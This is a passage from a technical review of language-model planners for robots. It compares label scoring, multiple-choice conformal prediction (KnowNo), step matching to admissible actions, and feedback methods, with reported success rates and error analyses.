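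Errors in affordance scores can matter just as much. Text2Motion's language model sometimes proposed actions that were absent from the value networks' training data, such as picking up the table, and the networks gave some of them very high estimates of success. Text2Motion therefore trained eight value networks for each skill and rejected any proposal on which their estimates disagreed too much. It set the limit by comparing the disagreement on ordinary training cases with the disagreement on 100,000 invalid cases per skill, which was about ten times as large.

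### Choosing a letter and asking for help

A program can avoid scoring labels by turning the decision into a multiple-choice question. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) does this in a system called KnowNo. The language model receives the user's instruction and a list of the objects present, and writes four different possible next steps. The program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", shuffles the five and assigns them the letters A to E. It then asks the model which option is correct and reads the probability of each letter as the next token.

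All the answers are now one token long, and no synonym of "B" competes with it. The wording of a step still affects how the model judges it, but the score is no longer a product of word probabilities. However, the letters introduce their own bias. GPT-3.5 favoured D and E over A and B regardless of what they stood for. Shuffling the options stops this bias from always favouring the same kind of step, but doesn't make the individual answers more accurate.

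KnowNo doesn't assume that a letter with a probability of 0.7 is right seven times in ten. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a threshold from past cases. Ren and colleagues collected 400 example scenarios and marked the correct option in each. For scenario $i$, they computed

$$\kappa_i = 1 - \hat f(\text{correct option}),$$

where $\hat f$ is the model's probability for that letter. A high $\kappa_i$ means that the model gave the right answer little credit.

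Suppose the user accepts failure in 15% of cases. The program sorts the 400 values from lowest to highest and takes the 341st as $\hat q$, because 0.85 × 401 rounds up to 341. In a new scenario, the program keeps every option with a probability of at least $1 - \hat q$. If $\hat q$ is 0.8, the threshold is 0.2. If the options have probabilities of 0.55, 0.30, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.02, the first two pass, and the robot asks a person to choose between them. If only one option passes, the robot carries it out without asking.

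The method works because the new scenario comes from the same source as the 400 old ones, so its $\kappa$ is equally likely to have any rank among the 401. The chance that it falls among the lowest 341 is 341/401, just over 85%, and in those cases the correct option passes the threshold. This result does not depend on the accuracy of the model's probabilities. A worse model produces a lower threshold and longer lists of options, so the user has to answer more questions, but the robot does not fail more often.

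That figure is an average over possible sets of 400 examples. To reuse one set, Ren and colleagues make the threshold slightly stricter, so that the guaranteed rate holds with 99% probability over the choice of set. For plans with several steps, they score each example sequence by its least probable correct step and set one threshold for whole sequences. If the correct option passes the threshold at every step, the whole plan is correct.

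The KnowNo tests used deliberately ambiguous requests, such as "place the bowl in the microwave" with a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter. On a mobile robot in an office kitchen, always taking the most probable letter gave a correct plan 62% of the time. With a target success rate of 85%, KnowNo reached 87% and asked for help in 67% of cases. A simpler rule, which added options until their probabilities passed a fixed total, reached the same success rate but asked for help in 81% of cases. In tests without the robot, KnowNo still produced 87% correct plans with GPT-3.5, despite that model's letter bias, but it asked for help 86% of the time.

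Ren and colleagues also applied the same threshold method to sentence probabilities. In a simulation with coloured blocks and bowls, again with a target of 85%, the robot asked for help this often:

| What was unclear in the request | Letter probability | Raw sentence probability | Length-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which object or colour ("receptacle" for a bowl) | 18% | 32% | 36% |
| Where to put it ("next to") | 69% | 82% | 88% |
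| How many ("a few blocks") | 79% | 100% | 100% |

Scoring letters worked better than scoring sentences each time, and length normalisation didn't improve the sentence results, so length can't be the whole explanation. One possible reason is that the prompt listed all five options when the model chose a letter, but didn't list the other options when it scored a sentence. The comparison is still the most direct evidence here against using a sentence's probability as a measure of usefulness, because it uses robot instructions and holds the promised success rate constant.

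The guarantee holds only if new requests resemble the calibration examples, the text describes the objects correctly, the person answers faithfully, and the robot can carry out the chosen step. In the kitchen, 87% of plans were correct, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks, below the 85% target, because it sometimes failed to carry out a step. The guaranteed rate is also an average over all requests, so a robot could meet it while failing most of the few requests that involve a microwave. For dangerous actions, an operator would want a separate calibration set or a fixed rule.

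A robot can also end up asking for help most of the time. In one test, a robot arm sorted three toy foods by a person's partly stated tastes. With KnowNo, 76% of plans were correct, which met the 75% target, compared with 41% without help. But KnowNo asked at least one question in 92% of trials. Many of those questions were unavoidable, since the robot couldn't know whether the person liked carrots.

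### Models that do not reveal their probabilities

Biderman and colleagues noted in 2024 that many commercial interfaces do not return the probabilities that scoring needs. Agia's team and Holtzman's team both got them through OpenAI's interface to its GPT-3-era models. To score labels, a program needs the probability of a complete text that it supplies. To score letters, it needs only the probabilities of a few candidates for the next token, so an interface that returns the most likely next tokens may be enough for KnowNo but not for SayCan. A model that the robot's builders run on their own computers can provide both.

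If a model doesn't provide probabilities, a program can ask it the same question many times and count the answers. Ren and colleagues tried this with 20 prompts, each with a different random selection of examples. It worked well at moderate success targets but took 20 times as much computation. In some scenarios the model never chose the correct option in 20 attempts, so that option scored zero, and asking the person more often eventually stopped improving the results.

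The program can also prompt the model to answer "certain" or "uncertain", or to list the options that might be correct. Prompting for a list gave the worst results of the methods Ren and colleagues compared. The "certain or uncertain" prompt did well at some success levels, but it has no setting that lets the user accept more questions in exchange for fewer mistakes.

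## Free-form steps matched to a fixed set of actions

A language model can also write each step in its own words, and a program then finds the closest action that the robot accepts. Huang and colleagues published a version of this method, called step matching, in January 2022, three months before SayCan. They tested it in VirtualHome, a simulated household with 42 kinds of action, such as walking to something, grabbing it or switching it on. Combining these with the objects they apply to gives 47,522 admissible actions. Scoring them all as SayCan does would take 47,522 runs of the language model for every step of a plan. With step matching, the language model only has to write the step, and a much smaller model compares it with the list of actions.

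### From a phrase to an action

The program first chooses an example for the prompt. It has 204 tasks with plans written by people, and it picks the one whose name is closest in meaning to the new task. After this example comes the name of the new task, and the program then builds the plan one step at a time:

1. The language model samples several phrasings of the next step (Huang and colleagues tried one and ten).
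2. A second model, Sentence-RoBERTa, turns each phrasing into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The program has already computed the embeddings of all admissible actions.
3. The program compares every phrasing with every admissible action and picks the action with the highest score.
4. It adds that action to the plan and to the prompt, in place of the model's own wording.
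5. It stops if the best score is below a threshold, if more than half of the phrasings are empty, or if the plan reaches a maximum length.

The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For a phrasing $\hat a$, an admissible action $a$ and an embedding function $f$,

$$C(\hat a, a) = \frac{f(\hat a) \cdot f(a)}{\lVert f(\hat a) \rVert \, \lVert f(a) \rVert}.$$

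The program then chooses

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a} \; \max_{\hat a} \big[\, C(\hat a, a) + \beta \, P(\hat a) \,\big],$$

where $P(\hat a)$ is the average log probability per token that the language model gives to the phrasing, and $\beta$ is 0.3. Log probabilities are never positive, so the second term is a penalty for phrasings the model considers unlikely.

"Watch horror movie" was one of the test tasks. Suppose the model samples three phrasings for a step, with these invented scores:

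| Phrasing | Average log probability | Closest admissible action | Similarity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "play a horror movie" | −0.2 | "watch television" | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| "turn on the TV" | −0.5 | "switch on television" | 0.90 | **0.75** |
| "open TV" | −1.5 | "switch on television" | 0.70 | 0.25 |

The model's most likely phrasing is "play a horror movie", but no action on the list is very close to it. "Turn on the TV" is less likely but closely matches "switch on television", so the program adds that action to the plan. The model then continues from the listed wording to write the next step.

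Huang and colleagues tried thresholds of 0, 0.4 and 0.8. This plan would continue at 0.4 but end here at 0.8, even though the match is correct.

### Executability and correctness

A plan is executable if the simulator can parse every step and no step breaks the rules of the household, for example by taking milk from a closed fridge. A plan is correct if its steps would complete the task, which Huang and colleagues had human readers judge.

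A plan can score high on executability and low on correctness, or the reverse. A program that makes the robot wander around the house is highly executable but almost never correct. Instructions that one person writes for another are usually correct, but the simulator can't parse them, and they often leave out obvious steps such as opening the fridge.

Language models showed the same split between executability and correctness. Of the plans written by the largest version of GPT-2, an older and much smaller model than GPT-3, 39.40% were executable, but annotators judged only 29.25% correct. Small models produced most of their executable plans by repeating the example in the prompt regardless of the task. The example was executable because a person had written it for the simulator. The largest GPT-3 model wrote detailed plans, and annotators judged 77.86% of them correct, but only 7.79% were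 executable.

The main experiment used 88 tasks, picked at random from 292 and kept out of the example set. The planner received only each task's name. Huang and colleagues ran the plans in seven simulated homes. Ten annotators, who did not know which method had produced each plan, answered yes or no to whether it would complete its task.

| Source of the plans | Executable | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
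| GPT-3 175B, free-form | 7.79% | 77.86% |
| GPT-3 175B, with the full matching method | 73.05% | 66.13% |
| Codex 12B, free-form | 18.07% | 64.87% |
| Codex 12B, with the full matching method | 78.57% | 54.88% |
| GPT-3 13B, free-form | 25.87% | 49.44% |
| GPT-3 13B, trained further on the example plans | 66.07% | 64.92% |
| People | 100.00% | 70.05% |

Matching made the plans of GPT-3 and Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, far more executable, but correctness fell by 10 to 12 percentage points. The size of the fall is uncertain because the correctness figures have standard errors of 5 to 9 points. However, correctness fell for both models, and each questionnaire mixed plans from all the methods, so strict or lenient annotators should have affected every method equally.

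Some of the drop in correctness is due to the simulator. When people wrote plans using only VirtualHome's actions, annotators judged those plans correct less often than GPT-3's free-form ones. For example, one person's plan for "Brush teeth" ends with picking up the toothbrush, whereas a free-form planner can write "brush teeth" as a step and a reader will accept it.

The tuning may also have contributed. Huang and colleagues chose settings such as the threshold by ranking test runs on executability and overlap with human-written plans, without using human judgements of correctness.

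Executability can rise without a loss of correctness. The smaller GPT-3 improved on both measures after further training on the example plans, although it started with much lower correctness than the large model.

An operator needs plans that are both executable and correct. When measuring how many plans were both, Huang and colleagues counted a plan as correct if at least 70% of annotators approved it. Of the human-written plans, 65.91% met both criteria. The best language model reached 35.23%, according to *VECSR* (Tudor, Arias and Gupta, 2025), a later study that reused some of the same tasks.

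### What each part of the method contributed

Huang and colleagues also removed one part of the method at a time and measured executability again:

| Part removed | Codex 12B | GPT-3 175B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.57% | 73.05% |
| Matching to admissible actions | 31.49% | 36.04% |
| Choosing an example similar to the task | 50.86% | 60.82% |
| Matching each step before writing the next | 55.19% | 40.10% |

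Matching mattered most, but GPT-3 still reached 36.04% without it, compared with 7.79% for its plain free-form plans. Much of the gain therefore probably came from showing the model a similar task in the right format.

The timing of the matching also mattered, especially for GPT-3. If the program waits until the model has written the whole plan, the model can't adapt to the simulator's wording as it writes, and one unusable step can lead to others. Matching each step immediately ensures that the model always continues from a list of valid actions.

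These changes had little effect on what the plans contained. The longest sequence of steps that a generated plan shared, in order, with a human-written plan stayed between about 22% and 25% of the longer plan's length. Even two people's plans for the same task overlapped by at most 48.9% on this measure.

Executability varied only from 68% to 79% across four sentence-embedding models, and the larger models were not consistently better. Averaging ready-made embeddings of the individual words, which ignores word order, gave about 47%.

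Shorter plans can't account for the whole improvement in executability. A plan with fewer steps has fewer places to go wrong, and matching shortened GPT-3's plans from 9.7 steps to 7.4 on average, but Codex's plans stayed at about seven steps while their executability more than quadrupled.

### Compound steps and early stops

Huang and colleagues examined the matched plans that annotators had rejected and found two main causes of failure. One was compound steps. The model might write "brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste", which takes several simulator actions, but the program can replace it with only one, so the rest of the step is lost.

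Newer models write compound steps too. Tudor and colleagues asked GPT-4o to plan ten of the VirtualHome tasks, without matching its steps to the fixed actions. One step in its plan for changing the bedding was to take the pillowcases off all the pillows. In VirtualHome, that means walking to each pillowcase and grabbing it. Tudor and colleagues' logic-based planner needed 30 steps for the whole task, while GPT-4o's plan had 12.

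The other cause was that plans ended too early. VirtualHome lacks some of the actions and objects that the tasks call for, so the best match scores below the threshold and the program stops. GPT-3's matched plan for "Make popcorn" is fully executable but doesn't produce popcorn, because it ends after the steps for going to the kitchen, finding the microwave and opening it. The free-form plan also included putting in the popcorn, waiting for it to pop, and adding butter and salt.

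### Silent substitution

Matching a step to an action with a different meaning is worse than stopping. Suppose the planner writes "turn off the stove", and the list contains "switch on stove" but no action for turning it off. The two phrases share an object and most of their structure, so their embeddings could easily have a similarity of 0.85. If the phrase has an average log probability of −0.2, the score is 0.79, well above a threshold of 0.4. The program adds "switch on stove" to the plan, and the model writes the next step as if it had generated that action itself. The finished plan doesn't show the substitution unless the program keeps the original phrase.

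The language model can't prevent this, because the ranking formula uses the probability of the phrase it wrote, which is the same for every action compared with that phrase. Only the embedding model determines whether "switch on stove" or some other action is the best replacement. SayCan's language model, by contrast, scores the label that the robot will act on, so it can give "switch on stove" a low probability after a request to make the kitchen safe.

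Some of the published plans are clearly wrong. With matching, GPT-3's plan for "Hang pictures" is to find some keys and put them on a hanger, the same plan it gives for "Hang keys". Its plan for "Pick up toys" is to find a toy, turn to it, point at it and wash it. Matching may not have caused these errors, since Huang and colleagues show only the finished plans, not the phrases GPT-3 generated before matching. The same sequence of finding, turning, pointing and washing also appears in the plans for putting on shoes and for emptying one's pockets into a bowl, which suggests that GPT-3 copied it from an example in the prompt.

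The threshold catches steps that resemble nothing on the list, but it can miss wrong matches between similar phrases, such as "turn off the stove" and "switch on stove". Raising it blocks more substitutions but also cuts more good plans short. Because the score includes the language model's confidence in its wording, the program can reject even a perfect match. At a threshold of 0.8, this happens when the phrase's average log probability is below −0.67, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about one half.

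A later system, *AgentSense* (2025), uses language models to write daily routines for VirtualHome to generate artificial household sensor data. It matches the action and the object separately, requiring a similarity of 0.8 for the action and 0.6 for the object, and considers only objects in the right room. If either match is too weak, the language model rewrites the line using the surrounding context, so the plan doesn't have to end at the first step without a good match. Matching the action separately also prevents a shared object from raising the score of a step with a different verb, but opposite verbs could still match if their embeddings are similar enough.

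Substitution is likely to be a bigger problem when the list of actions is short, because the closest action is then often less similar to the generated step. "Generative", the step-matching baseline for SayCan, uses a short list.

### Thirty skills and nine plan formats

In *Conditionally Combining Robot Skills using Large Language Models*, Zentner, Julian and colleagues (2023) matched free-form text to a list of only 30 skills. They used 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button on a coffee machine. The skills were short scripts from ten of the tasks, with descriptions like "put the gripper above the drawer handle". With a hand-written plan, they completed those ten tasks more than 90% of the time.

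The language model wrote one plan for each task before the robot moved. Each line paired a skill with a condition for using it, such as closing the gripper when it is open and around the drawer handle. A program replaced each skill with the nearest of the 30 descriptions, and each condition with the nearest of several hundred that the simulator could check. During the task, the robot repeatedly checked the conditions and ran whichever skill applied, so it could return to an earlier skill if a grasp failed.

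Zentner and colleagues compared nine formats for writing the plan, keeping the model (Google's PaLM 2), the skills and the matching rule the same. With the worst format, the robot could barely perform 3 of the 50 tasks, and with the best it reliably performed about 15. The best format looked like Python code, with a numbered outline of the steps at the top and comments explaining each one. GPT-3.5 did best with a different format.

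The format can matter so much partly because of the matching rule. Zentner and colleagues used string edit distance, which ignores meaning and counts the single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. "Release the gripper" is six edits away from "open the gripper" but only four from "close the gripper", so if these were the only two skills, the program would choose to close the gripper when the planner meant to open it. The rule worked well enough in their tests because the models nearly always kept to the expected wording. The best format also had the model reason through the task before writing the plan, and the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of that reasoning from the effect of more consistent wording.

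### What has changed with newer models

GPT-3, Codex and PaLM 2 are now old models, and planners today usually get more information before they write a plan. Huang and colleagues' planner had neither the list of actions nor any view of the home. *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (2025) describes several ways to supply more information. ProgPrompt lists the available actions and objects in a Python program given to the model, and LLM-Planner adds error messages to the prompt so the model can replan after a failed step.

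*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) still uses step matching as a backup. In its household text game, the agent can request the list of admissible actions at any time and is told to use only those, but the software matches whatever the agent writes to the closest admissible command.

None of the recent studies repeats Huang and colleagues' measurements with a frontier model. Tudor and colleagues came closest with GPT-4o, but they did not measure executability because they expected it to be very poor without matching. Twelve people judged its ten plans, and the scores for the individual tasks average 62.5%, though the paper gives 65.91%. The plan for "Brush teeth" scored 91.67%, while the one for "Wash teeth" scored only 16.67% because it put turning off the tap before rinsing. Ten plans are too few to show whether GPT-4o is better or worse than GPT-3 when scores differ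 this much between near-identical tasks.

*Structured Self-Consistency* (Xu, Huang and Zhang, 2026) measured execution in VirtualHome, but with two small models of 7 billion parameters each. The models received the starting state of the home and had to write actions in a fixed format. Qwen2.5-7B's plans ran without errors 37.40% of the time and reached the goal 32.46% of the time. Its plans failed to run much more often than they ran but missed the goal.

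Xu and colleagues improved these results by sampling five plans, discarding any with invalid actions or formatting, and choosing the most common plan among the rest. This raised Qwen's execution rate to 42.30%. For OpenPangu-7B, which made more formatting errors, the execution rate rose from 17.70% to 34.10% and the rate of reaching the goal from 14.43% to 32.59%. Discarding invalid plans avoids silent substitution because the program doesn't have to infer which action the model meant.

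Larger models have improved greatly at the whole task. In *TaskGround*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave models a full description of a home and an indirect request, such as getting a cup and table ready because a grandson is about to call. When the models wrote the actions directly, GPT-4o reached the goal in 8.0% of the VirtualHome tasks and GPT-5 in 45.5%. The failures include both misunderstood requests and invalid actions, so these figures don't measure how often the actions were executable.

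In the system that Li and colleagues propose, the language model picks out the relevant objects and lists the conditions that should hold, such as the dirty cup being inside the dishwasher. A program adds conditions the model may have missed, such as closing the dishwasher before starting it, and works out the actions. With this system, GPT-4o reached the goal in 49.0% of the same tasks and GPT-5 in 73.5%.

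Frontier models still produce invalid commands, which make up a widely varying share of their errors. *SMH-Bench* (2026) tests language models on controlling smart-home devices, which is simpler than controlling a robot. When the models had to give all their actions at once, failed requests and unreadable output made up 22.7% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's errors but only 0.9% of GPT-5.4's. Using the wrong name for part of a command accounted for 18.2% of DeepSeek-V3.2's errors. These are shares of errors, not of all attempts, so they don't show how often each model fails.

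Valid commands don't guarantee that a robot finishes the job. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) includes a simulated run in which Claude Opus 5.5 had to put a mug in a microwave and close the door. The robot could keep moving, but the model used up its allowance after 24 rounds and nearly 22 minutes without completing the task.

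## Success rates and failure cases of the two methods

Ahn and colleagues compared scoring with free-form generation on 101 kitchen instructions, using PaLM for both. SayCan, the scoring method, chose the right skills for 84% of the instructions, but only 67% when it used PaLM's scores without the affordance scores. The Generative baseline, in which PaLM wrote the steps and a program matched them to skill labels, planned 74% correctly.

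A plan counted as correct if at least two of three human judges agreed that its skills would fulfil the instruction. The judges accepted any sensible order, so the robot could bring a sponge before or after throwing away a can. Plan success does not measure whether the robot successfully carried out the skills.

| Type of instruction | Number | SayCan | Scoring without affordances | Generation with matching |
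|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single skill ("let go of the coke can") | 15 | 100% | 73% | 87% |
| Abstract nouns ("bring me a fruit") | 15 | 67% | 53% | 53% |
| Abstract verbs ("restock the rice chips on the far counter") | 15 | 100% | 87% | 93% |
| Spelled-out commands ("move the rice chips to the far counter") | 15 | 93% | 93% | 100% |
| Embodiment (similar requests from different starting points) | 11 | 64% | 18% | 36% |
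| Requests collected from the public | 15 | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Long tasks | 15 | 73% | 67% | 60% |
| All | 101 | 84% | 67% | 74% |

In a family of 15 instructions, each instruction accounts for almost 7 percentage points, so most of the differences within a row are small. SayCan leads most clearly in the embodiment family, where the right plan depends on where the robot is and what it is holding.

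### What the comparison isolates

SayCan's ten-point lead over Generative combines the effects of scoring and of affordance information. The version of SayCan without affordance scores helps to separate them:

| | Without affordance scores | With affordance scores |
|---|---|---|
| **Labels scored** | 67% | 84% |
| **Steps generated, then matched** | 74% | Not tested |

When neither planner had affordance scores, generation did better than scoring, by 74% to 67%. SayCan's advantage in this test therefore seems to come from its affordance scores rather than from choosing labels by probability. Surface form competition may have lowered the scoring result, since it doesn't affect a model that can use its own wording.

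Ahn and colleagues did not test generation with affordance scores. They explain that generating a step does not give the probabilities of the other options, so SayCan's formula no longer applies. But a program could still look up the affordance score of the matched skill and have the model generate a different step if the score is low.

The family results correspond to 85 correct plans for SayCan, 68 for scoring without affordances and 75 for generation. A simple test shows how easily chance could produce gaps of this size. For two planners with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ on $n$ instructions each, and an average rate of $\bar p$,

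$$z = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{\sqrt{2\,\bar p\,(1 - \bar p)/n}}.$$

If the planners were equally good, $z$ would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about 5% of the time.

| Comparison | Correct plans | *z* |
|---|---|---|
| SayCan and generation | 85 and 75 | 1.7 |
| Generation and scoring, both without affordances | 75 and 68 | 1.1 |
| SayCan with and without affordances | 85 and 68 | 2.8 |

Neither SayCan's lead over generation nor generation's lead over plain scoring is conclusive. Only the benefit of the affordance scores passes the usual threshold.

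This test assumes that each planner received different instructions. They all received the same ones, so a paired test would be more appropriate. That test requires the result for every instruction, but Ahn and colleagues give results only by family. If, for example, SayCan succeeded on 15 instructions that generation got wrong and failed on 5 that generation got right, the paired test would give a $z$ of 2.2. SayCan's lead could therefore be real, although the published figures don't establish it.

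The choice of examples in the prompt adds further uncertainty. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *LOTA-BENCH*, tested language models that score a fixed skill list in simulated homes, without affordance scores. The success rate of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters ranged from 9.62% to 17.79% across different random sets of twelve examples. PaLM is much larger and may be less sensitive, but a comparison that uses a single prompt could easily be off by several percentage points.

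SayCan's lead over generation was much larger with a weaker language model. With FLAN, SayCan planned 70% of the instructions correctly and generation only 43%, a difference of about four standard errors. SayCan with FLAN planned 47% of the long tasks and 64% of the embodiment tasks correctly, while generation with FLAN failed on all of them. Replacing FLAN with PaLM improved generation by 31 percentage points and SayCan by 14. Better language models may therefore benefit less from a fixed list and affordance scores, but two models are too few to establish a trend. The team also didn't test FLAN's scores without affordances, so the results don't show which part of SayCan made up for the weaker model.

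### From a correct plan to a completed task

Ahn and colleagues report execution success for SayCan but not for generation or for scoring without affordances, so the comparison of the two methods covers only plans.

SayCan completed 74% of the tasks in the mock kitchen, where the robot's skills were trained, and 60% in the real kitchen. Its plans were almost as good in the real kitchen, where 81% were correct, but the robot carried out only about 74% of its correct plans there, compared with about 88% in the mock kitchen. (The real-kitchen results for individual task families add up to slightly less, with 80 correct plans and 59 completed tasks out of 101.)

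Unreliable skills affected long tasks most. SayCan planned 73% of them correctly in both kitchens but completed only 47%. Small failure rates compound over many steps, so if each skill works 95% of the time, a nine-skill plan succeeds only 63% of the time.

In 21 trials of the drawer skills, which the team added later, SayCan planned every task correctly but completed only 33%, because the robot often didn't open the drawer wide enough or close it fully. The robot never managed to put away both a Coke and a Pepsi.

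### Errors in scored plans

Most of SayCan's failures on long tasks happened because the language model chose "done" too soon, for example after the robot had brought one of two objects. The prompt may encourage this, since nine of its example plans end as soon as the robot has put down its first object and only five continue with another. On long tasks, generation produced 9 correct plans and SayCan produced 11.

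SayCan correctly planned all 15 instructions with abstract verbs, but only 10 of the 15 with abstract nouns. Ahn and colleagues attribute the difference to the robot having to choose among 15 objects and five locations but only six verbs. The instructions included requests for a "lime drink", something with caffeine and something to quench the user's thirst. Affordance scores can't help much with such requests when several drinks are within reach.

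SayCan's trouble with negation may come from the wording of the request. A request for a snack that isn't an apple contains the word "apple", which probably makes "find an apple" a more likely continuation. Generation got only 8 of the 15 noun instructions right, so the difficulty is probably PaLM's understanding of the request rather than scoring itself.

**Misjudged affordances.** In the embodiment tasks, the team asked the robot to put a Coke can on the far counter, starting from four different states: beside the user, at the table, at the table with the can in its gripper, and at the far counter with the can in its gripper. In the last case the robot only has to put the can down. Without affordance scores, the language model receives the same text each time, so its plan can't suit all four. Scoring without affordances got 2 of the 11 embodiment tasks right, and generation got 4.

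SayCan got 7 right, and Ahn and colleagues attribute most of its failures to wrong affordance scores. SayCan's fixed score for placing could contribute.

A skill can fail despite a high affordance score, and SayCan then continues as if it had succeeded. The comparison may still count the plan as correct even though the robot never picked up the object.

Overall, Ahn and colleagues attribute 65% of SayCan's errors to the language model and 35% to the affordance scores, but they don't state how many errors they counted. The 16 wrong plans SayCan made in the mock kitchen can't be split in those proportions. The 37 wrong plans from both kitchens combined could be split into 24 and 13, but other totals would also fit.

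Choi and colleagues give a more detailed breakdown for GPT-3, which scored a fixed list without affordances. They sorted its 162 failures on ALFRED, a set of simulated household tasks such as heating a mug or putting vegetables in the fridge:

| Cause of failure | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | 51 | Taking a pan instead of a pot |
| Wrong action | 46 | Picking up a tomato instead of slicing it |
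| No information about what is visible | 21 | Reaching for an object inside a closed drawer |
| Ignoring physical limits | 15 | Putting something on a table that is already full |
| Unclear or incorrect instruction | 19 | The user wrote "glass" but meant a cup |
| Misunderstood instruction | 10 | Confusing a desk lamp with a floor lamp |

Wrong objects and wrong actions account for 60% of the failures. A fixed list doesn't prevent a poor choice among the listed skills. Failures involving closed drawers and full tables make up 22% of the total, and affordance scores could have caught many of them.

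### Errors in generated plans

A model that writes freely can name objects that aren't there and actions the robot can't perform. In an example from Ahn and colleagues, a language model asked how a robot would bring someone an apple may answer that the robot could go to a shop and buy one. Step matching converts such an answer into actions the robot can perform, but it may substitute a different action without reporting the change.

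Generated plans also often skip preconditions, the conditions that must hold before an action can run. *CAPE* (Raman, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives several examples. A model planning how to organise a pantry told a simulated character to walk to the cereal and then put it in the pantry, without picking it up. In another task, Spot, a four-legged robot with one arm, had to prepare things for a run. The plan told it to walk to the shoes while still sitting down, and later to pick up an energy drink while holding a cap.

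To measure how much such omissions matter, Raman and colleagues ran the step-matching method in VirtualHome on 100 tasks in seven homes. They found that 72.52% of its plans were executable, close to the 73.05% that GPT-3 reached in the original tests. On Spot, with six tasks in two rooms, only 41.64% were executable.

### Feedback after each step

A common answer to these failures is to report the result of each step to the language model before it chooses the next one. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) did this with the same kind of kitchen robot as SayCan. The program adds short notes to the text of the plan, such as "[success: no]" after a failed grasp, and can also list the objects in view, as in "[scene: coke can, apple]". If the robot drops a can, the language model can choose "pick up the coke can" again, because the text no longer implies that the robot is holding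 it.

The success reports came from two networks that compared camera images from before and after each attempt. One estimated whether the robot had done what the skill label described. The other picked the skill label that best matched the change between the images. The program counted an attempt as successful only if both networks agreed. People supplied the lists of visible objects.

In its kitchen experiments, Inner Monologue kept SayCan's affordance scores and added feedback, so its results show the effect of feedback on a planner with a fixed skill library. They aren't evidence that generating free-form steps works better than scoring.

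| Tasks | SayCan | With success reports | With success reports and object lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Normal conditions** | | | |
| Picking up objects | 50.0% | 62.5% | 75.0% |
| Fetching and carrying | 50.0% | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| Drawers | 83.3% | 83.3% | 100.0% |
| **With deliberate disturbances** | | | |
| Picking up objects | 12.5% | 25.0% | 33.3% |
| Fetching and carrying | 0.0% | 25.0% | 75.0% |
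| Drawers | 0.0% | 44.4% | 44.4% |
| **All** | 30.8% | 48.7% | 60.4% |

In the disturbed trials, people deliberately made skills fail, which almost guarantees that a planner without feedback will fail too. In the normal trials, which better reflect everyday use, success reports alone helped only with picking up objects, and most of the improvement came with the object lists. The individual percentages are rough because the team ran only 120 trials on eight instructions, an average of 20 for each planner in each condition.

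Object lists from people are also more accurate than those a robot could produce by itself. When Huang and colleagues tested two object detectors on ten kitchen trials, one missed 28% of the objects. The other missed fewer, but about 60% of the objects it reported weren't there.

Feedback can introduce its own errors. If the detector misses a success, the robot repeats a skill it has completed. If the detector reports a success that didn't happen, the feedback gives the planner no advantage over SayCan. The language model also sometimes ignored the feedback and chose skills for objects that weren't in the scene.

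The team also tested feedback with generated steps. A small OpenAI model with 1.3 billion parameters wrote commands for a real robot arm at a table, such as picking up one block and placing it on another. The two tasks were finishing a stack of three blocks when the bottom block was hidden from the camera and sorting fruit from bottles. The researchers also added random errors to the arm's movements.

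| Information given to the model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| List of objects at the start only | 20% |
| List of objects updated after each step | 45% |
| Success reports after each step | 40% |
| Both updated lists and success reports | 90% |

Of the two kinds of feedback, success reports let the model retry a failed grasp, and updated object lists let it include a block it couldn't have known about at the start. Each task had only ten trials, but the difference between 20% and 90% is too large to be due to chance.

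### Explaining why a step failed

If a robot is told to walk while it is sitting down, trying again doesn't help. In CAPE, the system by Raman and colleagues, the language model writes a step, and the program matches it to an admissible action and checks the action's preconditions. If one isn't met, the program adds an error message giving the reason and asks the model for a correction. In the pantry example, the message was "I am not holding cereal", and the model responded with a step for grabbing the cereal.

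The researchers varied how much information the error message contained. They compared CAPE with plain step matching, with a version that tried other matched actions after an error but gave the model no message, and with their own reconstruction of SayCan.

| Planner | VirtualHome: executable | VirtualHome: correct | Spot: executable | Spot: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step matching | 72.52% | 38.15% | 41.64% | 16.67% |
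| Step matching, trying other actions | 76.43% | 38.89% | 75.00% | 13.33% |
| Reconstructed SayCan | 100.00% | 28.89% | 83.33% | 28.33% |
| CAPE, reporting only that a step failed | 97.57% | 41.11% | 75.00% | 18.33% |
| CAPE, giving the reason | 98.29% | 42.59% | 100.00% | 31.67% |
| CAPE, giving the reason and three example corrections | 98.57% | 47.04% | 100.00% | 45.00% |

In VirtualHome, telling the model that a step had failed was enough to make almost every plan executable. Giving the reason for the failure added little there but made a clear difference on Spot. Example corrections improved correctness in both settings. The Spot results are much less certain because they come from only 12 combinations of task and room.

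The correctness figures are lower than those from the original VirtualHome tests partly because Raman and colleagues showed annotators each plan only up to the first step the simulator couldn't run, so a good plan with one missing step could count as wrong. The annotators also often disagreed with each other, especially about the plans for Spot.

Models also resolved more errors when the error messages were more informative. Raman and colleagues counted an error as resolved if the plan got past the failed step before the next error occurred. In VirtualHome, the model resolved 26% of errors when told only that a step had failed, 42% when also told the reason, and 64% when also given example corrections. Trying other actions without an error message resolved only about 4%.

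The team also changed the rule for matching steps to actions. The original rule adds the similarity of the match to a penalty for unlikely wording. The new one multiplies two numbers between 0 and 1:

$$S_g = \frac{C(\hat a, a) + 1}{2}\; e^{P(\hat a)},$$

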